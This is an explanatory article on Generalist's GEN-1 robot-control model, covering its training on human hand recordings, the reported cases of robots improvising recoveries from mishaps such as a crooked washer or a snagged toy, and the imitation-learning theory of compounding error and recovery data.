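# Improvised recoveries by the GEN-1 robot model

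## What GEN-1 is and how it was trained

GEN-1 is an AI model for controlling robots, which the American company Generalist announced on 2 April 2026. The announcement, *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery*, reported that robots running the model recover from mishaps with movements they were not explicitly trained to make, such as using the other hand to turn a washer that has been bumped askew. Generalist calls this improvisation, meaning that the robot handles an unexpected situation without a predefined behaviour.

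Whether a movement counts as untaught depends on what Generalist taught the robots. Generalist trained them in stages, on very different kinds of data.

### Generalist and its robots

According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), Generalist was founded in 2024 and is based in San Mateo, California; about half the staff work near Boston. Its founders are Pete Florence, chief scientist Andy Zeng and chief technology officer Andrew Barry. Florence came from Google DeepMind, where he helped create PaLM-E and RT-2, two early systems that applied what large models learn from images and text to controlling robots. Barry had worked on the four-legged robot Spot at Boston Dynamics. Dotson (2026) reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* that the company raised $400 million in June 2026 at a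 valuation of $2 billion.

The robots are fairly plain. Barry described the usual set-up as "two arms at a desk" in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), an interview from the weeks after the announcement. Generalist builds its own grippers but buys the arms from other manufacturers. It reasons that the arms can't be the bottleneck, since people can already do useful work with them by remote control. GEN-1 uses this equipment to fold T-shirts and cardboard boxes, pack phones into cases, pack blocks, service robot vacuum cleaners and sort car parts into kits. The company has also put its models on wheeled robots, but most of its demonstrations take place at a table.

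### Scripts and learned policies

Most factory robots repeat a program. An engineer specifies where the arm moves and when the gripper closes, and each part must arrive in the same place and orientation. If a washer lies two centimetres from its expected position, the gripper misses it unless the engineer wrote an instruction for that case. Robotics and Automation News (2026) contrasted GEN-1 with such robots, which depend on fixed programming and a controlled environment.

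Barry's own work on Spot shows how far good engineering can take this approach. His team taught the robot to open doors by dividing the job into sections and writing a controller for each. He described each controller as a funnel, a metaphor from control theory for the set of situations from which the controller will still bring the robot to where it should be. The robot gets through the door if it is inside one of the funnels, but has no suitable instruction if it is outside all of them. Barry told Automated that with the new models the funnel is "just wildly bigger", but he gave no measurement.

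GEN-1 uses a learned policy instead of such a script. The policy is a function, a = π(o), that takes in the robot's sensor readings (the observations, o) and outputs its next movements (the action, a). The function is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. The most common training data for robots are demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task that pair the sensor readings at each moment with the movement the person made next. The network predicts a movement, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the person did and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. For GEN-1's predecessor, GEN-0, Generalist measured one such difference as the squared distance between the two movements, ‖a* − â‖², where a* is the recorded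 movement and â the predicted one. Nobody specifies in this procedure what a washer is, or that the robot should pick it up again after dropping it.

Reinforcement learning is another kind of training. The robot attempts the task itself and receives a score, called the reward, for how well it did. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A policy trained this way can learn movements that no demonstrator made, whereas one that learns from demonstrations is mostly limited to copying them.

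A rollout is one run of a policy on a robot. During a rollout the policy works in a closed loop, meaning the robot keeps sensing while it acts. The arm moves a little, the sensors register the new state of the table, and the policy uses that information to compute the next movement, until the task ends. A robot without the loop would plan its whole reach at the start and carry it out without sensing along the way. In an essay on what it calls physical commonsense, Generalist gave an everyday example of the closed loop in people. When something heavy starts to slip, a person briefly sets it down to get a better grip. This unplanned move is a response to feeling the slip, so a robot that had stopped sensing could not make it.

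### Pretraining on human hands

Generalist trains its models in two broad phases. Pretraining covers a huge range of activities, most of them unrelated to any job the robot will later do. Post-training then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task and robot.

Generalist says the base model behind GEN-1 was pretrained without any robot data, which is unusual. Instead, people recorded the data with their own hands, using cheap devices that the company designed for the purpose. Barry called these both gloves and a handheld device, and the company has elsewhere described a pair of handheld grippers. They record sensor data and the wearer's hand movements. By April 2026 the dataset contained more than half a million hours of recordings. This is roughly consistent with the company's figures from November 2025, when it reported 270,000 hours and growth of over 10,000 hours a week.

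Barry told Automated that Generalist at first mailed the wearable devices to strangers with instructions as loose as "Do your laundry", and that many recipients were too confused to take part. The company now works mainly through partners with large workforces. Some people wear the device in their ordinary job for extra pay, while others are paid to wear it while doing whatever they like. Barry said the company tells them that the recordings will train robots. Thousands of the devices are in use worldwide, in homes and workplaces.

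The established alternative is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance and the robot's own sensors record the result. The advantage is that the data come from the machine that will do the job. But every hour of recording needs a powered, working robot and an operator, and the task has to be set up where the robot is, while a person with a pair of gloves can record in a bakery. Generalist also argues that teleoperation produces lower-quality data. Teleoperators feel no force from the object, see the scene poorly and have to deal with delayed commands, so they move slowly and stiffly, while people using their own hands work at normal speed. A policy trained on teleoperated data learns the same slow, stiff movements.

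The drawback of this choice is that a human arm differs from a robot arm and the pretrained model has never driven a motor. Generalist reduces the difference by making the recording device and the robot's gripper similar. Barry said that during its first year the company built robots mostly to check that skills from the recordings would transfer to a machine, since half a million hours of useless data "would be a disaster". The range of grippers has widened since then. In *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, a July 2026 post, Generalist counted about 9,000 variations in the dataset, including off-the-shelf tools and 3D-printed or modified fingers.

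Since 2023, many robotics groups have built vision-language-action models by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements. Others build world models, which predict how a scene will change. Generalist (2026) declined both labels for GEN-1 and stated that about 99% of its parameters are trained from scratch on the company's own recordings, rather than carried over from another model. Two years earlier, there would have been too little physical data to do this. Barry argues for training from scratch on the grounds that a network has limited capacity, and whatever part of it holds the contents of Wikipedia is not available for friction and the feel of objects. That is plausible, but Generalist offers no side-by-side test of GEN-1 against a version built on a vision-language model.

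Barry said the team once tried removing the remaining 1% of parameters and found that performance fell, but has not repeated the experiment with the larger dataset. He suspects the model could now do without them. Generalist has not said what those parameters are or where they came from.

### Post-training on about an hour of robot data

Training uses robot data only in the second phase. Generalist used about one hour of it for each task in its April results. In that hour, the model has to adapt to both the task and the robot's body, both of which are new to it. The company credits the whole recipe with average success rates of 99% on several tasks.

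The basic technique is fine-tuning, which continues adjusting the model's parameters on the small new dataset. Generalist measured how much fine-tuning changed GEN-1's parameters for a set of new tools, and found changes of between 2.5% and 11.4% relative to the pretrained model. A power screwdriver required a larger change than a pair of tongs. The fine-tuned parameters therefore remain mostly close to their pretrained values. But a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour, and one can't tell from the percentages which movements come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning.

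Barry described a task that required the robot to stuff a hose into a foam pad. The first round of data had left out an action that the robot needed. He spent about two hours performing that action over and over, trained a model overnight, and the next day the robot did it. He calls this "programming via data collection".

Generalist says GEN-1 relies on reinforcement learning and "multimodal human guidance" as well as demonstrations. It credits learning from experience with part of the model's speed, which can exceed that of the demonstrations. The announcement does not describe the rewards or the human guidance, give the number of practice runs for each task, or specify whether those runs count towards the one hour.

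These gaps matter for the claim about improvisation. A movement missing from the demonstrations for a task may still appear somewhere in half a million hours of people handling things, or the robot may have found it during practice and received a reward for it. Neither would be explicit teaching in the ordinary sense, but an observer can't tell from watching the robot which of the two produced the movement.

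### What Generalist has not disclosed

Generalist has not published GEN-1's parameter count or architecture. The announcement describes "a large multimodal model that emits actions in real-time", which could fit many designs. It also mentions new forms of paged attention, a way of managing memory in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Barry also described his field's models as giant transformers. These statements establish that GEN-1 is a transformer but reveal little else about its design.

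Generalist has also not described Harmonic Reasoning in enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild it. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced the term and explained it as training models to think and act at the same time. A robot can't always pause to compute the way a chatbot can, because a box sliding off a table will fall in the meantime. For GEN-1, the company mentions "an evolution" of the way it uses Harmonic Reasoning while the robot is running. Its July analysis of tools treats harmonic reasoning as one part of the architecture, between sensor processing and actuation.

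Generalist says it is "even more accurate to refer to GEN-1 as a system" than as a model. Other components run alongside the trained parameters while the robot works, and the company says they critically improve performance but does not list them. When a GEN-1 robot rescues a misplaced part, this surrounding software may therefore contribute to the recovery along with the trained network. Outsiders cannot take the system apart to check, because Generalist made it available at launch only to early-access partners.

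### GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

GEN-1 is the second of three Generalist models, and stories about them are easy to confuse. GEN-0 came out in November 2025 and ran in the company's first public live demonstration, at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. Generalist reported that GEN-0's error in predicting the next action, measured after post-training, fell along a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for each task. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

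GEN-1 followed five months later, with more data, more computing power and changes to the training methods. GEN-1.5 arrived in August 2026, and its main advertised ability is learning a short task from a single demonstration. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, its pretraining had by then run for more than eight months, so it began around the end of 2025, well before GEN-1 was announced. GEN-1.5 therefore seems to be a separately trained model rather than GEN-1 with further training, and what one model can do is weak evidence of what the other can do. Generalist's research page lists no model newer than GEN-1.5.

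## What the robots did when something went wrong

Generalist and people who have watched its robots report about a dozen cases of a robot getting past a mishap or an awkward situation. The reports range from a video filmed by the company's technology chief to a few words in a list. Several of the cases involve models older than GEN-1.

### The washer in the car-parts task

The most detailed GEN-1 case comes from sorting car parts into kits. Andrew Barry told Automated that in the washer routine, one hand picks up the washer and puts it on a shelf, then the other hand picks it up from there and puts it into a slot.

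When a knock leaves the washer crooked in the gripper, it no longer lines up with the slot. A person would turn it between finger and thumb, but Generalist's grippers are pincers, with few ways to turn something they are already holding. Something else has to support the washer while the grip changes, and the three recoveries that Generalist lists each use a different support. The robot can set the washer down and pick it up again. It can push the washer partway into the slot, which holds it while the gripper lets go and takes a better hold. Or it can use its other hand to turn the washer while the first hand holds it. Roboticists call the second recovery extrinsic dexterity, meaning that the hand uses a surface, gravity or other outside help to make a movement that its own fingers can't make.

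Generalist attributes all three to GEN-1 in a single sentence about what the robot can do. It doesn't say how often the robot did each one or dropped the washer instead.

Barry saw the two-handed turn while filming the robot being hit with a hockey stick. One blow left the washer badly placed in one gripper. The other hand came across and turned the washer in mid-air while the first hand kept hold of it, and the robot then put it in the slot. Because Barry witnessed this particular event, the two-handed turn is the best supported of the three recoveries. The robot also wasn't just repeating part of its normal routine, which, as Barry describes it, never has both hands on the washer at once. But the team wanted good footage, so they were likely to keep a blow that ended well, and Barry did not mention how many others there were.

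Video also supports something close to the simplest recovery. *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* (Hofer, 2026), an article in the magazine of the retailer Digitec Galaxus, described robotic hands grasping and inserting car parts that had slipped out of place. Neither Hofer nor Barry mentioned a washer braced in the slot, so the only support for that recovery is Generalist's one sentence.

### Crumpled shirts

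Generalist filmed GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts in a row without human intervention. Cloth has no fixed shape, so one bad tug can leave a shirt in a heap unlike any in the demonstrations. Generalist writes only that the model works out how to recover when "large deformable objects" end up in very unexpected configurations, without naming the objects or describing how the robot moved. The objects are probably T-shirts, but they could be cardboard, which also bends.

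Hofer described a video in which the robot's hands refold a shirt that had moved out of place. This is a milder problem than a crumpled heap, because the robot may only need to start the usual fold from a new position.

SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) gives the most dramatic version, but only to illustrate the company's general claim. It describes fabric that curls and wrinkles, shirts that flip inside out, and an AI that quickly fixes the mess, and it presents the shirt as what a classic example "could be". Turning a shirt right side out would be impressive because the robot would have to reach inside and pull the fabric through, but Generalist's announcement contains nothing so specific.

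Hofer also quoted Felix Yanwei Wang, a Generalist researcher, as saying in a different video, "Nobody has programmed the robot to learn from mistakes - and yet it does." Wang added that the robot does this for free. He probably meant that the behaviour took no extra work, since Generalist's essay on physical commonsense also uses "for free" to describe corrections that don't look scripted. The English version of Hofer's article is a machine translation, so the wording may not be exactly Wang's.

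"Learn" is the more misleading word, because learning from a mistake would mean doing better the next time, whereas the robots in the video Hofer described corrected the mistake in front of them. Wang, who works on the robots, was describing their behavior in general. Hofer did not tie the remark to the shirt, the car parts or any other task, so it doesn't add another case.

### The toy stuck in a bag

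Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026) opens with a robot whose job was to open plastic bags on a conveyor belt and stuff a plush potted plant into each one. One toy snagged halfway in. The robot paused, took hold of the other side of the bag with its other arm, and picked the bag up, which was not part of its job. It shook the bag until the toy slid all the way down, then put the bag back on the belt.

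Forbes published the story on the day Generalist announced GEN-1, but its description of the scene does not name the model. GEN-1 is a reasonable guess. In the announcement, Generalist lists "shaking a bag to seat an object" among several improvised behaviours. But it attributes them to pretraining on large amounts of data without specifying which model produced each one, and its robots had been shaking bags since well before GEN-1.

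According to Forbes, the robot paused "as if assessing its work". "Assessing" is an interpretation of the pause, which is all a witness could have seen. Robots also pause for more ordinary reasons, and the description is not enough to tell why this one did.

The toy was already partly inside the bag when the robot acted. Repositioning the toy before bagging it would be a different behaviour, because it would prevent a snag instead of dealing with one. Neither Forbes nor Generalist reports GEN-1 doing this, and Hofer, whose filmed examples are the shirt and the car parts, does not describe a bag. Generalist does list "reorganizing misplaced items" directly after the shaken bag, but as a separate entry.

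### Misplaced and falling objects

Generalist also gives only a phrase about the misplaced items, and doesn't name the task, the items or the cause of the disorder. The phrase could describe a robot moving a car part from the wrong slot to the right one, or pushing scattered blocks back together.

The last entry in the list, "reaching for falling objects", is just as short, and a robot can reach for an object without catching it. An object that drops from 20 centimetres above the table lands in about 0.2 seconds. To catch it, the robot would have to detect the fall, move the arm and close the gripper in that time. A late reach would show that the policy responds to a falling object, but it would not rescue the task.

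These two are the weakest of the GEN-1 cases. The company mentions them in a passage mainly about how such behaviour can also be a liability, and may not have meant them as reports of particular events.

### Missed picks, including some the robots had learned

The simplest mishap is a gripper closing on nothing. Barry raised it with Automated to explain why he cares about improvisation in ordinary work. He said people are not especially accurate with their hands but nearly always finish a task because they pick again after a miss. He sees the same behavior in Generalist's models, though only in "glimpses" and not every time. He was speaking about the models in general and did not describe a particular object or rollout.

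Later in the interview, Barry described a case that looks the same but has a different cause. Some robots always missed an object before picking it up. While recording the demonstrations, a person had missed, tried again and succeeded, and the miss stayed in the training data. Nothing in the data marked it as an error, so the policy learned it as part of picking up the object. Barry said he could point out such moments in the company's videos.

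When a robot in those videos misses an object and then picks it up on the second try, it may be recovering from a mistake, or it may be reproducing a demonstration that included the miss. A single short clip can't show which, but repeated runs would help. A learned miss should recur across runs even when nothing has disturbed the object, whereas a real recovery should happen only after something has gone wrong.

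### Cases from before GEN-1

Barry's best-known story is about a much earlier model. Barry did not name it, but told Automated that it was one of the first with a pretrained base. The team had taught a robot to pick up a small plastic bag with its left hand and shake it. On one rollout the robot picked up the bag with its right hand, shook it and completed the task. The team's first reaction was that they had never taught it to do this. Co-founder Andy Zeng was sure that somebody had used the right hand while recording the task, but he searched the recordings and found no example.

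Barry did not mention any disruption in the baggie case, and he did not explain why the robot used the other hand, so this is an example of an untaught action but not clearly of a recovery. It is easy to confuse with the case of the toy on the conveyor belt, since both involve a robot shaking a plastic bag. The team had taught the robot to shake the baggie, so only the choice of hand was unexpected, whereas with the toy, both picking up the bag and shaking it were unexpected.

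The venture capital firm boldstart also describes a hand switch in its post *GeneralistAI*. The robot had been doing a task repeatedly with its right hand. Something in the set-up changed, and on the next attempt it used its left. The post doesn't name the task or the model. This may be a separate event, or it may be a misremembered version of the baggie story with the hands reversed. boldstart gives a reason for the switch, which Barry's account does not, but without knowing what changed, one can't judge whether the left hand was the better choice. The firm has also invested in Generalist since the company's founding, so it has an interest in the story.

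The GEN-0 cases are easier to pin down, because Generalist published them as video clips with its essay on physical commonsense. The company had pretrained the model with GEN-0 and then post-trained it on several long tasks. Generalist describes four moments:

- In a task that involved putting a washer into a tight foam slot, the washer slipped. The robot caught it and then pushed it into the slot with two nudges.
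- While packing a box, the robot had to fold in a cardboard tray before inserting the edge of a flap. It folded the tray with the other finger of its gripper. Generalist calls this a recovery, which implies that an earlier movement had failed, but does not describe the failure.
- In a task that involved picking a Tic Tac container out of a bin, the container lay against the wall, where the gripper's fingers would not fit around it. The robot nudged it away from the wall and then picked it up.
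- In another packing task, the robot flipped an accessories box, grasped it again straight away and patted it down into the lid. Generalist mentions no mishap here.

The GEN-0 and GEN-1 robots were both fitting a washer into a slot, but the GEN-0 robot caught a washer that was slipping, while the GEN-1 robot straightened one that was still in its grip. The container started in an awkward place rather than slipping or falling there, and the robot dealt with that before trying to grasp it.

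The accounts of two other demonstrations are less detailed and don't describe how the robot responded to any particular disturbance. In one, a robot copied Lego structures after a person showed it what to build, and according to the essay, the model nudged, reoriented and recovered as it worked. In the other, from Generalist's *Research Preview*, a robot folds a box, coils a long bike chain lock inside and closes the lid, whose flaps must line up to within millimetres on both sides at once. The company writes that the robot adapts to disturbances during this task, and that the arm is strong enough to crush the box, so the robot can't make up for a badly placed flap by pushing harder.

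Generalist presented the improvised use of a brush and dustpan as an example of what the later GEN-1.5 could do, so it is not evidence about GEN-1.

### Four kinds of response

The cases fall into four groups according to how the robot's action relates to the task it had learned. In the first, the robot repeats the usual action from wherever the object has ended up. In the second, it changes its grip on the object and carries on. In the third, it reaches the goal by another means, such as a shake instead of a push. In the fourth, it adds a preparatory step that makes the usual action possible.

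| Kind | Case | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an attempt | Grasping a slipped car part again | GEN-1 | Press description of a video |
| Repeating an attempt | Refolding a displaced shirt | GEN-1 | Press description of a video |
| Repeating an attempt | Picking again after a miss | Not named | Barry's general remark |
| Changing the grip | Setting the washer down and regrasping it | GEN-1 | Company statement |
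| Changing the grip | Bracing the washer in the slot | GEN-1 | Company statement |
| Changing the grip | Turning the washer with the other hand | GEN-1 | Company statement and Barry's eyewitness account |
| Changing the grip | Catching the slipping washer | GEN-0 | Company clip |
| Changing the grip | Flipping and regrasping the accessories box | GEN-0 | Company clip |
| Another means | Lifting and shaking the bag to free the toy | Not named, possibly GEN-1 | Press account |
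| Another means | Picking up the baggie with the right hand | Early pretrained model | Barry's eyewitness account |
| Another means | Folding the tray with the other finger | GEN-0 | Company clip |
| Preparatory step | Nudging the container away from the wall | GEN-0 | Company clip |

Some of these recoveries could fit in another category. Setting the washer down and picking it up again repeats an action the robot had already learned, so it could also count as another attempt. It is listed under grip because the robot was still holding the washer and put it down to get a better grip. The GEN-0 washer recovery combines a new grip with a repeated push.

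Repeating an attempt is the least demanding recovery, because the robot treats the part like any other part lying on the table. Turning the washer in mid-air is more demanding, because both hands have to work on it together, which the usual routine never requires. Shaking the bag is even further from the original task, since it has little in common with stuffing a toy into the bag except the result.

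The table leaves out misplaced items and falling objects because Generalist describes them too briefly to classify. Tidying the misplaced items would count as a preparatory step if the robot did it so that it could pick them up. The only clear example of a preparatory step is the GEN-0 robot with the container.

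## How a learned policy can recover from a disruption

A robot recovers from a disruption when its own actions return the task to a state from which the robot can finish, as when the robot running GEN-1 straightened the crooked washer. Robustness and replanning work differently, though they can look much the same on video.

### Recovery, robustness and replanning

A robot is robust to a disruption if the disruption never affects the task, so the robot has nothing to recover from. Barry told Automated that a visitor to one demonstration asked what would happen if the lights went off. The team turned them off, and the robot kept working; "you can't even tell", he said.

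Replanning means working out an explicit new plan, such as a list of steps, and then carrying it out. In *Recova* (2026), a paper on failed robot tasks, a language-model agent does this. The agent diagnoses the failure, picks or develops a correction and checks whether it worked. If no correction works, the system asks a person for help. The agent's diagnosis is visible in its output.

A policy of the form a = π(o) computes an action a directly from an observation o, without a separate planning stage. A crooked washer changes the observation, and the policy computes the next movement the same way it would for a straight washer. Something like planning may still happen inside GEN-1's network, since Generalist describes Harmonic Reasoning as thinking and acting at the same time. But the company has not shown that any of the recoveries involved a plan.

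*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, defines recovery more narrowly than Generalist does. When a run goes wrong at time t, a person takes control of the robot. The person's actions are a recovery if they end in a state that the demonstrations pass through before t, and a correction if they end in one that the demonstrations pass through after t. By this definition, setting the washer down to pick it up again is a recovery, because it takes the robot back to an earlier stage. Turning the washer in mid-air, which Generalist also calls a recovery, is closer to a correction, because the robot goes straight on to the slot.

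### Why copying demonstrations tends to fail

A policy trained only on demonstrations does best in situations that the demonstrators encountered. Eventually it makes a small mistake. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence gives examples: the gripper ends up in the wrong spot, misses a grasp or knocks an object over. The mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in the training data, where a second, bigger mistake is more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error.

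The problem arises only in systems whose outputs change their later inputs. A program that mislabels a photograph does not change the next one, but a robot that drops a washer changes what its cameras record afterward.

More demonstrations do little to help a policy learn to recover if they all go smoothly. Hu and colleagues checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery as they define it, and 16.58% contained a correction.

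Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding error can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 0 is a perfect step. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under the learned policy, and J(π*) is the same for the expert it copies. Let ε be how often the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

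J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

T appears twice because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps that an early mistake can spoil.

If a policy disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps in the expert's own states, then ε = 0.001. On a task of T = 500 steps, the guarantee allows an extra cost of up to 500² × 0.001 = 250, which is half the maximum cost of 500 for a whole run.

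The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. Suppose the first mistake ruins that step and every later one. The chance of completing all 500 steps without a mistake is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so 39% of runs go wrong, and the average run loses about 107 steps. If each mistake ruined only its own step, the average run would lose half a step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow with the square of T on some problems, so no better bound can hold for plain imitation in general.

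How long 500 steps last depends on what counts as a step. The robot arms in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper on Physical Intelligence's model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), receive 50 commands a second, so 500 commands take ten seconds. But many recent policies compute a stretch of movement at a time. The one in *RaC* predicts a second of movement, carries out half of it and then predicts again, so 500 predictions last just over four minutes.

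### Training on the robot's own mistakes

Errors compound much less if the policy has learned what to do after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task. An expert labels the states the policy reached, including the bad ones, with the action it should have taken there. The policy then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The original tests used two video games, a racing game and Super Mario Bros., rather than robots.

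If the policy's error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows roughly as Tε. With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.5 for u = 1 and 2.5 for u = 5, instead of 250.

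The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. An expert can do little to fix a crushed cardboard box or retrieve a washer that has rolled under a machine. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation. The error rate ε also covers different situations in the two bounds, and a rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in situations that follow the robot's own mistakes than in those the expert encounters.

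Labelling individual states is awkward on a real robot, so in a common variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it gets into trouble. The recorded takeover becomes training data.

### Barry's funnels

Barry's funnel metaphor, which he credits to the roboticist Russ Tedrake, describes the same problem geometrically. The state of a task is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as the angle of each joint and the position and tilt of the washer. Each quantity is one dimension of a space, and a run of the robot is a path through it. A controller's funnel is a region of this space with a wide mouth, because the robot can start from many states, and a narrow outlet, because those states all lead to nearly the same result. For a longer task, engineers chain funnels together so that each one empties into the mouth of the next.

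A policy trained on a few smooth demonstrations can recover only when the robot is close to the demonstrated paths. A small mistake moves the robot towards the edge of this region, and the next may take it outside. Recordings of corrections widen the region because they add paths that begin outside it and lead back in.

Barry argues that pretraining also widens the range of states from which the policy can recover, and by far more. He told Automated that when the model encounters a case absent from its training, it "will do something very reasonable". This could work because half a million hours of people handling objects cover many more states than one hour of robot data. A washer tilted in the gripper may not appear in that hour, but it may resemble a coin or jar lid that someone straightened between two grippers in the pretraining data.

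For some hand-built controllers, an engineer can prove how large a disruption the controller can recover from. Nobody can yet do this for a network like GEN-1, so an experimenter would have to measure it, for example by tilting the washer by 10, 20 and 30 degrees and counting how many runs the robot finishes at each angle, with and without pretraining. Generalist has not published such a test.

### The arithmetic of retrying

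Even a simple recovery, such as retrying a failed grasp, can make a large difference. Suppose each grasp attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the robot can always retry once, it fails only when both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the success rate rises to 99%.

But the robot can't retry after every failure. It may carry on with an empty gripper because the policy doesn't respond to the miss, or it may have knocked the object out of reach. If it can retry after only 80% of its failures, the success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, or 97.2%. Even unlimited attempts would raise the rate to only 97.8%, because after each failure there is a 20% chance that the robot can't try again.

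The difference adds up over a task with many grasps:

| | One grasp | Ten grasps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90% | 35% |
| One retry after 80% of failures | 97.2% | 75% |
| One retry after every failure | 99% | 90% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the chance of recovery, because a grasp that fails on a container lying against the wall of a bin will probably fail again. If the second attempt works only half the time, the 97.2% falls to 94%. Changing the method can help more than repeating the same grasp. A robot that first nudges the container away from the wall, as the GEN-0 robot did, is more likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first.

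Hu and colleagues argue that returning to an earlier stage of a task is often easier to learn than moving forward. In their example, a robot putting a shirt on a hanger has to insert the hanger into the collar in one particular way, but it can start again from many arrangements of the shirt on the table and the hanger above it. Returning to the start therefore takes less precision, and a policy needs fewer examples to learn it.

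GEN-1's 99% success rates do not measure how often the robot makes mistakes. A robot could reach 99% by almost never making a mistake, or by making a mistake in one of every ten attempts and fixing most of them.

### Where GEN-1's recoveries could come from

Generalist mainly attributes these recoveries to what it calls physical commonsense, an intuition for forces, friction and uncertainty that people acquire by handling things. Generalist argues that its recording devices preserve this intuition because people can feel the objects and soon stop thinking about the device, so the recordings include their fumbles and reflexive corrections. On this account, pretraining gives the model a prior, an expectation of which movement comes next in a given situation. The prior fills the gaps left by the hour of robot data. If people were fixing a slip in even 1% of the recorded time, the model would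 have about 5,000 hours of recoveries to learn from.

Calling a regrasp "commonsense" explains little, since it mostly means that the regrasp was sensible. The claim that the model learned to recover from recordings that include fumbles is more useful because it is testable. If it is right, a model pretrained on recordings without fumbles should recover less often.

GEN-1.5 offers some indirect evidence that improvisation comes from pretraining. Generalist reports that the model improvised more when fine-tuned for fewer steps, "presumably" because it stayed closer to its pretrained priors. If improvisation came from fine-tuning, one would expect fewer steps to reduce it. But the company gave no figures, and GEN-1.5 is a different model from GEN-1.

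Reinforcement learning from the robot's own experience is another possible source of recoveries. As in DAgger, the robot encounters situations caused by its own mistakes, but it learns from a reward instead of an expert. If it escapes from a bad grip and finishes the task in one run out of twenty, training makes the movements in that run more likely. Generalist does not connect GEN-1's practice to any particular recovery. The "multimodal human guidance", which Generalist does not explain, could also include people correcting the robot during runs.

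The robot also has to react in time. A policy that carries out half a second of movement before using new sensor readings can't respond during that time, and a dropped object falls more than a metre in half a second. GEN-1's real-time inference could therefore determine whether the robot catches a slipping part. It matters much less for a crumpled shirt, which stays where it is. However quickly the policy can react, it must also have learned a suitable response.

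These sources can work together. A recovery might come from a person's recording, become reliable through practice and succeed because the loop is fast. Generalist has published no experiment that separates their effects. In the closest comparison, from the GEN-1 announcement, Generalist reports success rates for servicing robot vacuum cleaners of 2% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining, 50% for GEN-0 with it and 99% for GEN-1. The rise from 2% to 50% is good evidence that pretraining helps the robot finish the task, but the company counted finished tasks, not recoveries. It also changed the data, computing power, post-training and inference between GEN-0 and GEN-1, so the rise to 99% can't be credited to any one of these changes.

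### Experiments that isolate a source

Other groups have run such experiments on their own robots and models. Those experiments show what each source can do, but not how much it contributed to GEN-1.

Learned policies often fail to recover after something goes wrong. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports how often four of them got past a failure without outside help. The rates were 30.77% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, 20.51% for Wall-X, 6.45% for ACT (2 of 31 opportunities) and 3.23% for SmolVLA. π0.5 has broad pretraining and ACT learns each task from scratch, so the gap between them fits Barry's claim about funnels. But SmolVLA, a small model, is also pretrained and did no better than ACT. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of pretraining.

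#### Recovery data

The *RaC* experiments isolate the effect of recovery data. Hu and colleagues first trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. When it was about to fail, an operator took over, moved the robot back to a familiar state and completed the current part of the task, and then the episode ended. The researchers left the training objective unchanged, so any gain over ordinary demonstrations had to come from the data.

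Hu and colleagues' method hung a shirt successfully in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed, another group's system, had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, but the comparison is rough because the robots and set-ups differed. In the researchers' own laboratory, the method needed at most half as much data to match training on ordinary demonstrations. It also beat HG-DAgger, in which operators mostly continued the task from wherever the robot had got stuck and rarely moved the robot back to an earlier state.

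Policies from later rounds of training recovered more often, and their success rate rose almost linearly with their recovery rate. But the later policies also had more data of every kind, so the recoveries may not explain all of the improvement. The policies also behaved differently. In one run of a simulated assembly task, a policy trained on full demonstrations never backed off to try again, and succeeded only after the arms pressed with excessive force until the part went in.

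*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) contains a similar test on models that replan explicitly. Without the recovery data, the models still recovered 39.12% of the time, compared with 65.47% with it.

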